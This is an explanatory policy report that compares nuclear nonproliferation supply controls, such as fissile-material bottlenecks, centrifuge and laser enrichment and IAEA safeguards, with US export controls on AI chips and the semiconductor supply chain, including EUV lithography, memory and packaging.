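# Nuclear Supply Controls as a Model for AI Chip Export Controls

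## Background: two systems of control and the case for comparing them

Supply-side control means limiting what others can build by limiting their access to materials, equipment or components. It differs from trying to change what they want, for instance by promising to protect a country so that it sees no need for its own weapon. Governments have used supply-side control against the spread of nuclear weapons for about fifty years. Since October 2022 the United States has tried something similar with AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and with the machines that make those chips. Researchers and company heads have compared the two efforts, some to recommend the nuclear system as a model and others to warn against it.

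Nuclear weapons looked like a good candidate for supply controls because a country needs more than knowledge to build one. The basic physics has been in textbooks for decades, but a bomb also needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither can be mined. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, so a weapons programme has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside a reactor and must then be separated chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes take specialised facilities and usually years of work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites historical cases in which access to weapon designs was not enough to produce a weapon. Suppliers who withhold fissile material and the equipment that makes it can therefore hope to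 stop a programme even if its scientists already know the physics.

### The nuclear system

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use through records, monitoring and inspections, known as safeguards. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Article III of the treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not meet these safeguards. The exporting countries also coordinate, chiefly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on what they will sell and to whom.

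Sastry and colleagues describe the nuclear control system as a patchwork that grew out of successive crises. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. They give the system some of the credit for the low rate of proliferation since 1945 and for the absence of any nuclear terrorism. They also concede that North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal procurement, and the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to several governments. It is hard to say how much credit the controls deserve, because countries that didn't want a bomb never tested them.

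### The chip controls

The chip controls have no treaty and no inspectorate behind them. They are national regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Several allies later adopted controls of their own. The American rules have changed direction more than once:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first broad restrictions on China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make them.
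- October 2023: the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) added a second performance threshold, to catch chips designed around the first, and extended the licensing rules to more countries.
- January 2025: the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out new controls on chips and on some closed model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them.
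- January 2026: the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and capped those sales at half the number shipped to US customers.
- November 2026: the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) turned to Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad.

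The November rule also removed most of the January 2025 framework from the regulations, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The summary describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, though progress has come "in fits and starts".

Like the nuclear system, the October 2022 rules cover both the finished good and the equipment for making it, so a buyer cut off from chips cannot import the tools to produce them instead. The stated purpose is different, because BIS justified its rules by citing one country, China, for its military modernisation, surveillance of its own citizens and weapons programmes, whereas the NPT applies one rule to every country except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

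### Who draws the comparison

An appendix to the paper by Sastry and colleagues develops the analogy most fully. Miners dig uranium ore and refine it into yellowcake, a concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, a factory turns raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model of lower or higher capability. Each chain is long, expensive and open to monitoring. Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which can be shared at almost no cost. Few companies can make chips, and an outsider can detect large concentrations of them, count them and keep them from a buyer.

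On that last count, the paper rates chips as more controllable than uranium. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while some steps in the chip supply chain have one. Belfield, who also worked on that paper, gives one to three companies for many of the steps. The figures are not quite comparable, though. Dual-use goods are industrial products that a weapons programme would also want, so the nuclear range counts the makers of those products and leaves out the much smaller number of organisations that can enrich uranium at scale.

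The appendix lists several ways the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them, and many techniques for verifying nuclear material do not work on them. A capable model also has far more uses than enriched uranium. The most serious difference, according to the paper, is that model weights can be published. Someone with a bomb design still needs fissile material, but someone who downloads a model can skip training and needs only the much smaller amount of computing power required to run it.

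Belfield's own paper calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes building a formal one on them, called the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards, much as Article III of the NPT ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. Only a few governments would need to join at first, because the critical companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the same objections that the NPT has faced, above all that it divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. The proposal also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that progress in AI will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power. The case for the agreement would be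 much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, broke that link.

Of the published strategies, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the comparison most directly. The paper, written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Governments would require a licence for each sale, notice of every resale or move, inspections of data centres, and verified disposal of old chips. The paper argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and the model's scores on standard tests.

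Hendrycks and colleagues have a different main target from BIS. They aim their nonproliferation measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Against a rival great power they rely on deterrence, through a mutual threat to sabotage each other's AI projects. They even hope that China will come to guard its own chips, for the same reason that Washington wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material. They don't fully separate the two targets, since their own example of smuggling has chips going from Singapore to China. Still, keeping a few hundred chips from a terrorist group is a very different task from holding back the world's second-largest economy, and nuclear experience applies differently to each.

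The writers also disagree, without acknowledging it, about what a chip corresponds to. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed, so one chip resembles one centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The difference matters for policy because nuclear material calls for measurement and accounting, down to small amounts, while enrichment equipment calls for export licences and attention to the many innocent-looking parts that go into it.

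Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared chips to finished nuclear weapons in response to the January 2026 decision to let the H200 into China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he told an interviewer in Davos, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported. Amodei argued that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted, and so would be selling a rival something it cannot yet make.

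### Who rejects it

The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They address calls by the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and argue that three differences invalidate the comparison.

One difference is generality. Nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of the bomb, and reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every sector, most of them unrelated to weapons. A regime built around a weapon would, they argue, emphasize the wrong things and neglect what AI can do for prosperity.

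The second difference Horowitz and Kahn describe bears most directly on export controls. They argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, and they accept that a few companies dominate the most advanced production. But they expect that dominance to pass as Chinese firms catch up, and they point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips and to better algorithms that get more out of the same hardware. They contrast this with the "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" of nuclear technology, which overstates the difference. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the scarce input is the ability to enrich it, which is also a manufacturing skill that others can learn. The disagreement is therefore more about how long each kind of scarcity lasts than about whether a scarce input exists.

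The third difference is in strategic value. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude old one changes how other states must treat it, whereas the advantage AI gives its owner depends on how well it performs. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, might create a similar threshold, but they consider this unproven. They still see some value in export controls, which can give a country time before competitors catch up, and they say the policy question is how to use that time.

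*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an earlier article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Klyman and Piliero accept the other side's main premise that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few actors have the computing power to build advanced models. But they argue that AI lacks a line between civil and military use. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel in exchange for agreeing not to enrich uranium themselves. Power stations can run on those terms. No comparable limit separates a safe AI system from a harmful one, since a model that helps chemists find drugs may help someone else make a nerve agent. (The nuclear line is less clear than the article suggests. France, for example, separates plutonium from spent fuel as part of its civil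 industry.) Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer releases a model openly, hardly anything can stop its spread. They propose that governments instead agree on rules of conduct, modeled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted what navies did without limiting their ships.

The two camps are closer on that last danger than their titles suggest, because Sastry and colleagues also treat published model weights as the weak point of any chip-based scheme. Much of the critics' case concerns models, which can be copied freely, while the proposals they criticize mostly concern hardware.

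Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has been blunter. Speaking to a class at Stanford University some time after Amodei's remark, he said that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processors, that he recommends them to family and friends, and that nobody would recommend an atomic bomb. He concluded, "So that analogy is stupid," according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. His objection is fair if a chip is being equated with a warhead, but weaker if chips are being compared with fissile material, because the controls cover only a small part of the market. The October 2023 rule exempts chips for consumer applications, and Belfield puts the most advanced AI chips at under one per cent of all high-end chips. Both executives also have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes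 with Chinese developers who would like to buy them.

### How to tell whether a nuclear lesson carries over

Most of these writers defend or reject the analogy as a whole, which makes the dispute hard to settle, since chips resemble uranium in some ways and not in others. It is more useful to take the nuclear lessons singly and put each through the same test:

1. Name the mechanism, that is, the steps by which a control slowed a weapons programme or failed to.
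2. Name the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check whether AI chips meet those conditions today, and for how long they are likely to.

A lesson carries over where the conditions hold, and only as far as they hold.

The critics give two good examples. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and say that it works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Whether chips meet that condition depends on who can make what, and by when. Klyman and Piliero describe fuel arrangements in which a country gives up enrichment in return for electricity. This trade is possible only because a country can benefit from nuclear power without the dangerous step of enriching fuel itself. AI chips alone do not separate the benefits from the danger in this way, so a similar bargain for AI needs some other way to separate them. Belfield's inspected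 data centres are one attempt to provide it.

The test can also favour chips. Belfield observes that they are hard to stockpile, because each generation falls behind within years or even months and a company at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, stays usable for decades. Stopping chip sales may therefore give a supplier a kind of leverage over past customers that no seller of fissile material ever had.

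## The nuclear bottleneck: fissile material and the equipment that makes it

Nuclear supply controls focus on fissile material production, which *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the most difficult step in building a weapon. The uranium and plutonium routes begin with the same ore, and suppliers guard some steps much more closely than others.

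### From ore to highly enriched uranium

Most uranium ore comes from Canada, Australia and Kazakhstan, according to Popular Science's *Instant Expert*. Mills concentrate the ore into yellowcake, and conversion plants combine it with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at fairly low temperatures. Enrichment plants need uranium in this form.

Controls on uranium ore are light. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) include a "trigger list" of goods that members should sell to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Natural uranium is on the list, but exports of less than 500 kilograms a year to any one country are exempt. For plutonium and enriched uranium the limit is 50 "effective grams", a unit that adjusts uranium for its enrichment and counts plutonium gram for gram, so the plutonium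 limit is ten thousand times lower. International inspectors also left mines alone for decades. As Acton points out in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was the first agreement to extend IAEA monitoring to them.

Natural uranium is a poor point of control. A few tonnes contain enough uranium-235 for a bomb, while the fuel for one large power reactor takes well over a hundred tonnes a year, so a weapons programme could hide the uranium it needs in ordinary trade. Many countries also have some ore of their own, and the ore is useless as an explosive until someone enriches it.

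Enrichment, not the supply of ore, therefore limits the spread of the bomb, as Acton's figures from 2016 suggest. Seventy-one states and Taiwan held more than a minimal amount of nuclear material, but only 14 states ran enrichment plants. The gap overstates the technical difficulty of enrichment, since most of the others could buy reactor fuel and had no reason to make their own. Still, Acton estimates that a state starting from nothing would need at least a few hundred million dollars to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs.

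The trigger list also covers conversion plants, which are harder to do without than any particular enrichment method. Even the newest laser process starts from uranium hexafluoride, according to *SILEX*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Controls are tightest on enrichment, which can turn uranium that cannot explode into uranium that can. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, and in practice weapon designers want at least 80 per cent. The same plant can produce all of these grades. Under the suppliers' guidelines, members should therefore sell enrichment plants only to NPT members in good standing that accept wide-ranging inspections, and should seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 per cent. They should also not share the know-how for manufacturing the equipment.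 Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, has supplied centrifuges even to the United States and France as a "black box", which lets operators run the machines without learning the classified parts of the design.

### From reactor fuel to plutonium

In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. The plutonium is mixed into spent fuel that is intensely radioactive. To extract it, a state needs a reprocessing plant, where remotely operated machines cut up the fuel behind heavy shielding and a chemical process separates out the plutonium.

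Reactors are the easier part to buy. When Acton wrote, companies from seven countries sold power reactors, and the United States had exported them since the 1950s on condition that buyers accept monitoring. Most designs need enriched fuel, but a reactor that slows its neutrons with heavy water or very pure graphite can run on natural uranium, so a state that has one can skip enrichment. The trigger list partly restricts this route by covering heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, along with reactor vessels, control rods and fuel-handling machines.

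Suppliers apply the same special restraint to reprocessing as to enrichment. Acton counted ten states that reprocessed spent fuel. Most countries with nuclear power have chosen not to, so a government that asks for a reprocessing plant has a harder time explaining why it wants one. The United States tried to strengthen that pattern by example. President Ford announced a temporary halt to American reprocessing in 1976, and President Carter extended it indefinitely in 1977.

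A reactor is also large and hot, so an enemy can find and attack it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, as Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in Asterisk. Inspectors were less successful at detecting hidden nuclear work. The IAEA began to investigate the Syrian reactor only after the bombing, and Robichaud notes that Romania and North Korea both secretly extracted plutonium.

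### How a centrifuge cascade works, and which parts suppliers control

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder, called the rotor, that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum. As uranium hexafluoride gas flows through it, the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate near the wall. The machine produces two streams, one with a little more uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one with a little less.

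A single centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and can't produce a useful level of enrichment at a useful rate, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Centrifuges connected in parallel form a stage, and adding more of them lets the plant process more gas. The enriched gas from each stage feeds the next, which raises the concentration of uranium-235 further. Even with a first-generation design, 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach weapons grade, according to Wood and colleagues.

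Most of the controlled equipment follows from this description:

- Rotors and rotor materials: a faster rotor separates much better, but it has to be strong and light to survive the speed. Suppliers control high-strength steels and carbon fibre as well as finished rotor parts.
- Bearings: they must support the rotor for long periods with almost no friction. American scientists tried centrifuges during the Second World War and failed because nobody had perfected a reliable bearing for such speeds.
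- Frequency converters: these supply the motors with the unusual alternating current that they need.
- Vacuum equipment and housings: a vacuum reduces drag and keeps outside heat from disturbing the gas.
- Parts that resist corrosion: uranium hexafluoride attacks many ordinary metals.

Export rules typically cover such parts if they are "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment, a phrase that recurs in the American list reproduced by CustomsMobile. Ordinary industrial versions need separate rules and are much harder to police. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the non-nuclear components used in nuclear facilities. The bottleneck is therefore much tighter for complete enrichment plants than for their parts. In its guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group tells governments not to let a buyer defeat the controls by ordering components one at a time,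 and acknowledges that its members are still looking for a workable definition of a component.

A control list also gives buyers a reason to choose whatever is not on it. Iraq built part of its secret programme in the 1980s around electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War and dropped because it consumed so much electricity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, Iraq chose the method because it was relatively simple and because Iraq could buy the magnet material without running into export restrictions. The controls made Iraq's programme less efficient but did not stop it.

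### How centrifuges weakened the bottleneck

The first enrichment plants made supply controls easier to enforce, because few countries could afford one and none could expect to hide it. Gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment method for decades after World War II, pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass enriches the uranium by only a tiny amount, so a plant needs thousands of stages and hundreds or thousands of large compressors. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was one of the largest buildings that had ever been built.

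In the comparison below, the figures for separation and power density come from Wood and colleagues, and those for electricity per unit of enrichment come from an older World Nuclear Association page, copied on acamedia.info as *Uranium Enrichment*. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream, so a factor of 1 means no separation. The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort.

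| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor per stage | At most 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Electricity per SWU | About 2,500 kWh | About 50 kWh |
| Power used per square metre of plant | About 10,000 W | About 160 W |

The last row matters most for detection. At 160 watts per square metre, a centrifuge plant uses about as much power as a restaurant kitchen or canteen of the same size, so infrared cameras cannot identify it. Its pipes mostly run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out. Wood and colleagues conclude that sensors could not detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away, so sensors help only if inspectors already know roughly where to look. The building can also look like an ordinary factory.

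Satellite images can show large centrifuge plants, and in 2026 the analyst Hui Zhang used them to study the ones that China runs for its civil and military needs. But a state that wants material for only one or two bombs a year can use a much smaller plant. Iran worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before a non-governmental group revealed the programme in August 2002.

The IAEA's standard agreement of the early 1970s concentrated on declared sites, presumably, Acton suggests, because its drafters thought that nobody could hide the production of fissile material. The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War proved them wrong. Centrifuges only partly explain the failure to detect that programme. Iraq also used electromagnetic equipment, which needed a lot of power, but inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss even a conspicuous plant.

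Centrifuges also shortened the warning time at plants that inspectors do visit. A cascade holds so little gas and has so few stages that its operator could switch from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium within days. Diffusion plants respond far more slowly. Safeguards are meant to expose a violation early enough for other governments to react. Wood and colleagues argue that such a quick switch makes safeguards largely ineffective against a country with enough centrifuges.

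The technology then spread, mainly by theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco in the Netherlands, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. FAS's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* describes how the machine tools and strong materials that centrifuges require also became more common. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without any controlled imports.

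Suppliers could not give up the centrifuge, because it is the cheapest proven way to make reactor fuel and all commercial enrichment now depends on it.

### Laser enrichment: judging a technology in advance

Regulators usually learned what a new enrichment method meant for proliferation after it had spread, but laser enrichment gave them a chance to consider the implications beforehand. The leading version, SILEX, comes from the Australian company Silex Systems. A finely tuned infrared laser affects uranium hexafluoride molecules that contain uranium-235 slightly more than the others. This changes how those molecules behave in the gas flow, so other equipment can separate them.

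Laser plants could ease the bottleneck further, in the ways that centrifuges did. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant producing enough material for at least one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Procurement would also change, because suppliers tightly control the special steel and carbon fibre that centrifuge rotors need, whereas powerful lasers and precision optics have many civil uses, as CSIS notes. Ryan Snyder's 2021 slides for the National Academies add that expertise in lasers is more widespread than in centrifuges.

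These risks are uncertain. Much of the evidence for SILEX's efficiency comes from the company that hopes to sell it, and outsiders cannot check the classified details. NTI also expects the lasers to remain hard for many states to obtain. The United States abandoned its own laser enrichment programme in 1999 after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion on it.

In 2009 a joint venture of General Electric and Hitachi applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build a commercial laser plant. Acton writes that the government might have asked whether other countries would try to copy the process if the plant made money, whether the company could keep its secrets for decades, and whether Silex would take its technology elsewhere if Washington refused. He did not think the right answer was obvious, but he complains that nobody in government tried to work it out before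 the NRC granted the licence in September 2012. By his account, the only detailed assessment came from the applicant and was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of the people who wrote it.

The American Physical Society petitioned the NRC in 2010 to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant assess the proliferation risks. The commission refused, and explained why in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It argued that a company lacks the intelligence information for a useful assessment, and that the job belongs to the State Department and other agencies. It also pointed out that the government had assessed SILEX in 1999, before letting the technology into the country.

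That last point weakens Acton's claim that the executive branch ignored the issue, but does not fully answer him. The 1999 assessment supported an agreement to move the technology from Australia to the United States. Whether a profitable American plant would encourage imitators is a separate question, and the natural time to ask it was during a licensing decision. The commission did accept that new methods might bring new problems. Its acting secretary, Bavol (2013), recorded in *Staff Requirements* that it had told its staff to check periodically that the rules could cope with technologies it had never licensed.

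The companies never built the plant. Uranium prices fell, and the licence ended in January 2021. The joint venture, now under different owners and called Global Laser Enrichment, applied again in 2025 for a site in Paducah, Kentucky. The NRC approved it after 16 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The company can install up to 6 million SWU of annual capacity, more than the 4.8 million that the United States produces today, but it has not yet made a final decision to invest.

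The supplier countries have also tried to plan for such technologies. Their guidelines let partners in different countries share know-how while they develop an enrichment method that nobody had shown to work on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Once the partners are ready to deploy a prototype, the usual black-box restrictions apply to any sale. The rule is sensible, but it depends on someone recognising when an experimental project has reached that stage.

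### Why governments could control this bottleneck at all

Bombs still need the same fissile material as in the 1940s, although enrichment methods have changed several times since then. Uranium-233 would work in place of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the United States has tested warheads containing it, but few countries have ever separated much of it. Iraq could switch enrichment methods but would still need enriched uranium. Governments therefore always know what a suspicious set of purchases would have to produce, even if they do not recognise every machine involved.

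Civil industry has little use for weapons-grade uranium, so suppliers can refuse to sell it to almost everyone without hurting a large market. Power reactors need low-enriched uranium, which most countries are content to buy, and enrichment typically makes up no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity. Suppliers have a weaker argument for refusing a country that wants its own enrichment plant. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if national enrichment cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of nuclear power. A government can call that a reasonable price for energy security, but a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could also make material for dozens of weapons a year.

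Inspectors can also weigh fissile material. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in the product or the waste, or remain inside the plant. Inspectors can compare the plant's records with their own measurements, and a shortfall suggests that somebody has removed material. Because measurements are inexact and inspectors check only samples, they can offer only statistical confidence that nothing is missing. Even so, outsiders know enough about the quantities to estimate the world's supply. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, put it at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025.

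This kind of accounting works only at plants that inspectors know about. Acton thinks that finding small, undeclared centrifuge plants is almost certainly the IAEA's biggest technical challenge.

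## The chip bottleneck: lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging

An AI accelerator, the kind of chip US export rules target, has two main parts. Processor dies, thin rectangles of silicon that carry billions of transistors, do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Different companies make the two parts, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC usually joins them. All these companies rely on machines they could not build themselves. A government that wants to deny someone AI chips could intervene at any of these steps, but only some steps have few enough suppliers to make control practical.

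### One accelerator, from design to server

The table is ordered by stage of the accelerator supply chain. The design share comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the fabrication share comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate of component supply. The memory shares are rounded from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

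| Stage | Main companies | Home countries | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Three companies have most of the market |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Five companies have most of the market |
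| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One supplier |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC: about 90% |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals such as Amkor and ASE | Taiwan, United States | Leading AI chips rely on TSMC |
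| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Supermicro and others | Mostly Taiwan and the United States | Many companies |

Chip design is expensive but fairly open to newcomers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation and will cost more than $700 million for 3 nanometres. (These names refer to manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.) Big cloud companies can afford that. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei also designs accelerators, which made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

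Designers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they depend on specialised software from three main companies. Having so few suppliers makes access easier to restrict, but software is easy to copy, and a supplier can do little about a copy that a customer already has. A design is also of little use without a factory that can make the chip.

The factory, or fab, starts with a polished silicon disc called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and etches away or adds material where the pattern allows. Repeating this for dozens of layers builds the transistors and the wiring between them. Epoch AI estimates that the processor dies leave this process about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging follows about 8 weeks later.

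TSMC's lead is larger for more advanced chips. It had a record 72.5 per cent of the market for manufacturing other companies' chip designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that figure includes older and simpler chips. For the generations used for AI, its share is closer to 90 per cent. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but they make far fewer for outside customers.

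Controlling server assembly, at the end of the supply chain, would give governments little leverage because companies in several countries can mount finished accelerators on boards and install them in racks.

### What an EUV machine does

Fabs print circuits with light, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. Engineers use a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

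The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula gives a limit of about 36 nanometres for these machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the limit falls to about 10 nanometres even with a numerical aperture of 0.33. ASML's newest "High NA" EUV machines reach 0.55, for a limit of about 6 nanometres. Fabs work somewhat above these limits in practice.

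EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Inside the machine, a powerful laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns each one into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of the lenses used in a DUV machine. The light reflects off a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and more mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine, which weighs about 165 tonnes, has to repeat this process quickly and accurately enough for mass production. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives a speed of 230 wafers an hour for its current standard model, up from 160 for the previous one.

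No law stops another company from selling EUV machines. Nikon built prototypes but gave up, while ASML kept going with money from its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in the company in 2012 to help pay for the work. ASML then bought Cymer, the Californian company that developed the light source, and shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. It worked on the High NA version for almost ten years before releasing the first full-specification machine in 2025. That year it spent €4.7 billion on research and development and bought from 5,100 suppliers.

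A few of those suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the only source of ASML's lenses and mirrors, according to longform.social, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin. A rival would therefore need to reproduce several companies' skills and make the resulting parts work together. The American light source also gives the US government leverage over the Dutch machine.

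ASML sells few of these machines. Tom's Hardware reports 48 in 2025, for €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each.

### Fine patterns without EUV

A fab can use several exposures on a DUV machine to print finer lines than the formula allows for one. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, shifts the pattern sideways and prints the lines in between. Two exposures can halve the distance between lines, and four can quarter it. In another method, the fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film in place of each line. TSMC used such methods for its first 7-nanometre chips, before it adopted EUV.

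Four exposures take about four times as long as one, so a fab needs more lithography machines to produce the same output, and more etching and coating equipment for the steps between exposures.

Patterning a layer in several passes also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Each pattern must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and each pass can introduce defects. If each pass ruined half a per cent of the chips, to take an invented figure, a design with ten critical layers would lose about 5 per cent of its output with one pass per layer and about 18 per cent with four.

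A ban on EUV therefore makes each advanced chip more expensive and reduces how many a given number of machines can produce, but it does not set a firm limit on what a country can make. Both effects grow as the patterns get finer. DUV machines are also easier to get. ASML sold 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, Nikon makes them too, and many are already in Chinese fabs.

### Memory and packaging as limits of their own

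An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by using stacks of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. Vertical wires run through each stack, and thousands of short connections link it to the processor. Ordinary packaging cannot fit that many connections into such a small space, so TSMC's CoWoS process places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring.

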